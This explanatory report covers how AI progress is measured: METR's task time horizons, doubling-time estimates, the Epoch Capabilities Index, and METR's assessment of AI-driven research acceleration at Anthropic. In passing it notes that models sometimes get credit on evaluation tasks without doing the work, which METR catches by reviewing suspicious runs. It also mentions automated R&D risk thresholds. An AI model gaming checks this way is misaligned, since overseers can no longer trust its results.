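These studies measure different things. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, which is a lot for models that reason at length. If a new model charges a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many, each attempt costs half as much. The expected cost of a correct answer also depends on the success rate. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 20% of the time, a correct answer costs five cents on average.

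Prices also reflect competition, cheaper chips and how much profit a company wants to make. Ho and colleagues avoided these influences by looking at training compute instead. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves ability when the training recipe stays the same. They then calculated how much less compute newer frontier models needed for the same ability. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. This is very uncertain, because the estimates based on the first two generations were fivefold and fourfold, while the third was about twentyfold.

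Falling prices have practical effects soon after a new ability appears. According to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several measures. Developers train for some of these benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

A price trend also needs a score that some model has already reached. When a model first solves a problem that no earlier model could solve at any cost, there is no previous price to compare it with.

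## What does the length of task a model can finish tell us?

METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because people already understand hours of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

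### The method

METR estimates a time horizon as follows:

1. It collects tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.
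2. It pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. It runs the model on each task about eight times (six in more recent tests) and counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a person achieves.
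4. It fits the usual logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are then (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>.

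For an invented example, suppose a model attempts 50 tasks six times each, with ten tasks at each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 60 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 52 | 87% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 38 | 63% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 26 | 43% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 18 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 16 | 27% | 20% |

The best fit has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. The model succeeded in only 43% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, but the curve has to fit the results at all five lengths. It also gives a horizon for any other success rate, *p*:

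$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the number in brackets is ¼, so this model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Because a single curve covers every task length, results at one end affect the estimate at the other. If the invented model had failed all its attempts at four-hour tasks, the curve would be steeper. Its 50% horizon would fall to about 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon would rise to about 20 minutes, making the model look more reliable even though it had completed fewer tasks.

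Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours in early 2026. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its curve shallower. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to nine hours, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one.

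### Two sets of tasks

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven were eight-hour machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates of how long 21 of the tasks take.

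In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let a model get credit without doing the work. The table gives three models' horizons on the old and new suites, with 95% intervals, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
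| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, minutes | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5, minutes | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), minutes | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |

Both columns show the same models. GPT-5's horizon went up by 55% and GPT-4's went down by 57%, mostly because METR changed the tasks.

### How precise is a time horizon?

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. To calculate the interval, METR randomly redraws the groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

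It leaves out the considerable errors in the human times. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models. When measurements are noisy, METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

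Ignoring failed human attempts instead makes time horizons look too short. If three people give up on a task after eight hours and a fourth finishes it in six, it counts as a six-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that allowing for the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%. The two errors partly cancel out, though it isn't clear which is larger.

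Growth in time horizons is much better established than any single horizon. If METR includes unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's changes less. ErnestScribbler found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### What a five-hour horizon doesn't mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, published a list of common misreadings through METR. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

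A five-hour time horizon refers to work that would take a person five hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work on its own for that long. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less.

A model with a five-hour horizon will also fail some tasks shorter than five hours, and trying again may not help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks suit the model can therefore get a success rate well above 50%.

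Some work needs a far higher success rate, which Kwa puts at 98% or more for certain tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at 99% because it would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

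The human times also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors usually start out unfamiliar with the project, as a new employee would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore save an experienced programmer much less than five hours.

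Time horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of this gap, since they caused 75% of the failures on one of the benchmarks. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

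In some fields the measure doesn't work, because longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this slow decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a person can often find the answer by skipping through the video, and the model may not need much more skill for a longer one. Payment is also a poor measure in one collection of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on high-paying jobs as on low-paying ones.

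Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program can score the results. Tasks that need judgement are harder to test.

### Do a few well-known tasks decide the result?

In late 2025, critics pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Getting one or two more of them right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

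Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were only six of these, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The critics suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack, in which case the estimate partly reflected a safety decision.

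They also objected that HCAST's developers had published descriptions of the tasks. A company could train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at other work. It might do this by accident, because AI companies have good commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning.

METR has tested for the most direct form of this problem, memorised solutions. It has published the full instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks and asked that nobody train on them. If models had memorised these solutions, they should do worse when METR counts only the 194 private tasks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, and sometimes the horizon rose.

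Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done extremely well on the suite's five RE-Bench problems, all of which are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at this kind of problem, which involves making something run faster or score higher.

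That is fairly good evidence that the models didn't memorise the tasks, but they may still have been trained on similar problems, because HCAST's published descriptions cover private tasks too. It also supports the critics' complaint about the number of tasks, since a handful accounted for much of a 12-hour horizon.

The method's main result doesn't depend on those 14 tasks. The trend covers six years and models with horizons from seconds to hours, and other benchmarks show similar exponential growth.

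The logistic fit uses no release dates, so a year without better models would show up as a flat stretch. Some of the critics were therefore wrong to argue that the curve practically guarantees steady growth. The choice of curve matters more for individual models than for the overall trend. Reasonable alternatives reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and increased their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. Even a 35% error is small compared with the 3,300-fold growth from GPT-2 to o3.

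### From three minutes to thirty

METR's formula assumes that doubling the length of a task makes it harder by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. The simpler of their two models is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta f(\log t))}}$$

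where α is an AI model's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. They let the data determine the shape of *f*, requiring only that longer tasks never come out as easier. If *f* is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's, except that β is the same for every model.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

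This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changed the horizon estimates for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and it moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. The fitted curves for the strongest models hardly changed. To compare the new curve with the straight line, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left a fifth of the task groups out of the fitting and predicted the results on them. The new curve predicted the results more accurately on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of.

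*BRIDGE* (2026) had found that a straight line fits well, with human time and difficulty sharing 81% of their variation. The two findings are compatible, because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. But *BRIDGE* uses the line to estimate, from a task's difficulty, how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. That should work poorly in the flat stretch, where difficulty gives little indication of whether a task would take a person 3 minutes or 25.

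Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into time. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability, even though the minutes on its vertical axis are misleading in places. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

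### Is a year of work a single task?

METR warns that estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its January 2026 task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

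Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that longer tasks can extend the scale indefinitely. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) asks whether a horizon of several weeks would mean very much.

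A one-hour task, such as finding out why a program fails a test, is nearly impossible to split between people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to divide, but the pieces keep affecting one another. A month-long project divides quite well, since one person can build an online shop's checkout page while another works on the stock list. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time.

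Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. She compares large projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. A mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture might be an exception.

METR already applies this reasoning to its own tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could easily split them up. If most month-long projects are also collections of shorter tasks, there may be few real month-long tasks for measuring a month-long horizon.

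It would also mean that AI systems could take on very large projects once they could reliably do tasks of, say, 80 hours. Some copies of a model would act as managers and divide up the work, and others would complete the parts. The time horizon would then stop being useful just as the systems became capable of projects of almost any size.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, even with good written plans. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself be a two-month task. But AI models are cheaper than people and could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate. By early 2026 they had already produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The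 results were imperfect, but better than the models' measured horizons would suggest. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, which probably made them easier to divide.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large *team* of people instead of one person. Suppose a project takes one person 160 hours, but a team can plan it in 10 hours, do the pieces in parallel in 20 and fit them together in another 10. Its team time is 40 hours, the same as for a debugging job that takes one person 40 hours and can't be divided. Team time seems to be a better measure of what makes a long task difficult. But METR has timed individuals on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and timing teams would cost much more.

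## Has the progress of language models sped up since 2024?

Language models have improved faster since 2024 than before on most measures that cover both periods. How much faster depends on the tasks and years counted, and most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics. METR's estimates of the doubling time, which is how long the longest time horizon takes to double, range from more than six months to less than three.

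| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | March 2025 suite | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | March 2025 suite | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 suite | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | March 2025 suite | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 suite | 89 days | – | 17 times |
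| November 2026 update | New, harder tasks | 3.6 months (110 days) | – | 10 times |

METR published the first five figures in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues published the last one in November. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies a number by about ten in a year. At that rate, if the best model can finish one-hour tasks today, the best model a year from now should manage ten-hour tasks. At the old rate of doubling every 196 days, it would manage tasks of a little over three and a half hours.

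METR changed the tasks between the last two rows, so the rise from 89 days to 110 isn't good evidence of a slowdown. The November figure isn't evidence of a further speed-up either, since it almost equals the 109 days METR had already found on its first suite. The table also understates the contrast between the early and recent years, because the 196-day trend includes the fast years.

### How new tasks changed the trend

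Changing the tasks is enough to change the doubling time. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two years later, the time horizon grew 34-fold on METR's first suite of tasks and 89-fold on its second. Those figures imply a doubling every 4.7 months and every 3.7 months, respectively. Growth was faster on the second suite because GPT-4 did worse on it than on the first, while Opus 4.5 did slightly better.

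METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rules for choosing them. Its new estimate of 131 days is within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval shows how much the estimate would vary with a completely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so a shift this large is more concerning than it would be if all the tasks were new.

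Some of the growth since 2023 may also come from an easy part of the scale, since Nguyen and Fithian found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks of two or three minutes. On the January suite, about three of the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fall in that range. But that part of the scale can't explain the fast growth after early 2025, because the best models' horizons had already reached about an hour by then.

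For the November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The January suite had become unreliable above 16 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the limit at about a work week, which is about 50% longer than 27 hours.

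The 27-hour figure is hard to compare with earlier forecasts because it was measured on new tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the January suite, so 27 hours is only a fivefold increase in about a year, half of what a 3.6-month doubling time implies. The likely reason is that the new tasks give lower horizons to older models too, as the January tasks did to GPT-4. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of something between 15 and 40, was nearly right, or that her March revision to more than 100 was an overreaction.

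The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's late-November reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of five hours might have a true horizon as short as about two hours or as long as more than eleven hours.

An error that grew with task length would affect the doubling time more. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make its time estimates for those tasks too low. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, but the 16-hour tasks would take a typical tester 32 hours. The horizon has then doubled five times instead of four, and the doubling time is 3.2 months, not 4. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether this happened and has asked METR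 for the data.

### The Epoch index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows progress speeding up. It uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes no relationship between ability and task length, so errors in METR's human times don't affect it. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to 2024 and announced that the rate of improvement at the frontier had "nearly doubled", as quoted by the Alignment Forum commenter matheus popst. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the rate had nearly doubled, the earlier rate would be a little over 7 points a year.

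Five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year therefore means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 7 points a year means one every 8.6 months. These rates agree fairly well with METR's figures, but the conversion comes from comparing the two measures, so some of the agreement is a result of how the conversion was made.

The November 2026 records seem to lie above the trend line. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. Fifteen months at 14 points a year would take the record to 167.5, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, almost six months early. AI Impacts wouldn't count this as a discontinuity, since its scale starts at ten years, but six months is a large lead in a field where the horizon doubles every few months. An error of a few points could explain part of the lead, but is less likely to explain all of it, because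 Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, is also at the top of the index.

### One line or two?

Two straight lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't show that the trend changed. A better test is whether two lines predict the results of models left out of the fit more accurately than one line does.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this kind of test on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data (for its index, everything up to June 2024) and checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data. It then added one data point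 at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the check, until the data ran out. It also removed data points to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

On the first three measures, the single straight line predicted progress less well than some alternatives. The best predictions came from two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This is strong evidence that something changed, though a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a second line, since the first reasoning models came out later that year. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test doesn't show whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating. Those two possibilities lead to very different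 predictions for 2028.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be smaller in other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that the length of the tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. However, four months is a short time for judging a trend.

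All these tests have few data points. METR's trend on the January suite uses 11 record-setting models, only some of which date from 2024 or later. Suppose the horizon really doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If METR's estimate is a third too low for the first model that year and 50% too high for the last, the horizon seems to grow ninefold, and the doubling time comes out at 3.8 months. The same two errors at the ends of a six-year trend would shorten the doubling time only from 6 months to 5.5.

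Estimates of the recent doubling time have varied a lot. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, after only a handful of new models had come out, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the same suite.

### Practice problems and longer answers

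The most popular explanation for the change in 2024 is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. This explanation is consistent with the timing, since developers began to use much more of this training when reasoning models appeared, and with the clearest gains being in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new direction for research.

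This training resembles self-play in some ways. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games, and a language model can learn from whether its program passes the tests. Neither is limited to imitating people, and developers can use more computing power to give either one more practice without collecting more human examples.

In self-play, however, the opponent improves at the same rate as the program, so the games stay challenging. A language model has no such opponent, so somebody has to provide new problems that are hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that it never succeeds. Each problem also needs a reliable way to check the answer. The rules of Go always determine the winner, but a software test may pass a program that doesn't work. For this reason, METR has people review suspicious runs in its own evaluations to catch models that got credit without doing the task.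 It is also unclear how far practice on mathematics problems helps a language model with other work.

Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, much as AlphaGo Zero did when it searched. If developers let a model think ten times as long but don't raise the limit again, its scores should jump once and then improve at the old rate. The trend gets steeper this way only if they keep raising the limit. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper trend, so longer answers could explain the jump and more reinforcement learning the steeper trend. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, because both changes arrived within a few months and reinforcement learning also teaches models to use long answers well.

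Even so, the new training had less effect than it might have. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning, and he thought progress had become somewhat faster without any very large jumps.

### Did more money do it?

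Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. More revenue pays for more chips, which should lead to better models.

Spending was already growing fast before 2024. It can explain a steeper trend only if its growth sped up, because steady exponential growth in spending would produce a steady trend. Revenue growth did speed up, but the largest increase came well after the change in 2024. METR has seen Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the recent acceleration there. Money can still help in other ways, such as by paying for more experiments, researchers and practice problems.

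AI's own contribution to research doesn't explain the change in 2024 either. matheus popst points out that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before AI models were helping researchers much with their code. The 18-month figure is a guess based on anecdotes, but the models of early 2024 could do only tasks that take a programmer a few minutes. AI assistance is a much more plausible explanation for whatever has happened since late 2025.

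### The slowdown that was due in 2026

matheus popst also suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because developers started the new methods from a very low level. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget. Multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total cost. Multiplying it by ten again increases the cost by more than 80%, and a third time makes the whole run over five times as expensive. If ability rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase, as playing strength does in Hex, the first two steps produce quick gains and the later ones have to wait for bigger budgets.

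Based on this reasoning, one forecast from early 2026 predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, which is equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

The forecast slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. METR's doubling time was still 3.6 months, and the records on Epoch AI's index were above the trend. The doubling time is weaker evidence against a slowdown, because a long trend responds slowly to recent changes. If the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months from the start of 2024 to May 2026 and every 7 months after that, the average doubling time over the whole period would still be under 4 months. The index records are stronger evidence because they came at the end of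 the period. The forecast could still turn out right for 2027, but by then AI's help with research may have changed the pace of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, though it provided free use of its models.

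METR concluded that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports simplified this finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, said that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. The earlier period in METR's comparison mostly falls after the change of slope in 2024, so if METR is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up a second time.

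The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

How much progress appears to have sped up depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

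The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On the public index, the record rose about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which is also about 1.4 times Epoch AI's trend of 14. A speed-up of 1.4 times across the industry would be consistent with one of 2 times at Anthropic, since Anthropic went from behind GPT-5 in August 2025 to ahead of everyone in November 2026.

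METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. It thinks other causes probably played a bigger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

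Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says this information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. So the public has a benchmark trend with wide error bars and METR's statement that the hidden evidence supports it. That statement deserves some weight, partly because, as Mowshowitz notes, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

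Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

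### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which make the same compute go further. If compute grows at a rate *c* and methods improve at a rate *s*, both on a logarithmic scale, the overall rate is *s* + *c*. To double that rate without any change in *c*, the rate for methods must rise by a factor of

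$$\frac{2(s + c) - c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

With compute growing fivefold a year and better methods cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, the factor is 2.9, near the top of Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of about four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

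The match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were 70% instead of 50%, tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times the labour. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

An experiment avoids that last problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This gain is relative to a model released within a few months of Fable 5, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the experiment was a pilot with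 a single task that had an easily measured goal. A model that helps this much with making code run faster may help much less with deciding which experiments to run.

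## Do rising scores mean that models do real work better?

METR's pilot measured how much Fable 5 helped people make a script run faster, and timing the script shows whether they succeeded. Few jobs have such a simple measure of success. AI tests tend to use tasks with exact instructions and results that a program can check, and developers train models on the same kind of task. Scores could therefore rise quickly while models improve much more slowly at other work.

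Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised AI benchmarks, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was very weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam, they point out, leaves out the skills that are difficult to test in a standard format. They think benchmarks in general have this problem, because the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles complex professional work. If they are right, harder benchmarks won't solve the problem as long as their tasks are still easy to score.

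### The case against METR's chart

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin applies the objection to time horizons. He starts with ways METR says its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task. The model doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and it can usually recover from a mistake. Its surroundings seldom change unless it changes them. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features, and none of the models it had tested by early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result.

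The 30% figure describes how good models were at one time, but METR's main claim is about how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar rate to tidier ones. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how fast models improve at work without automatic scoring. METR's later study of nine other benchmarks has the same limitation.

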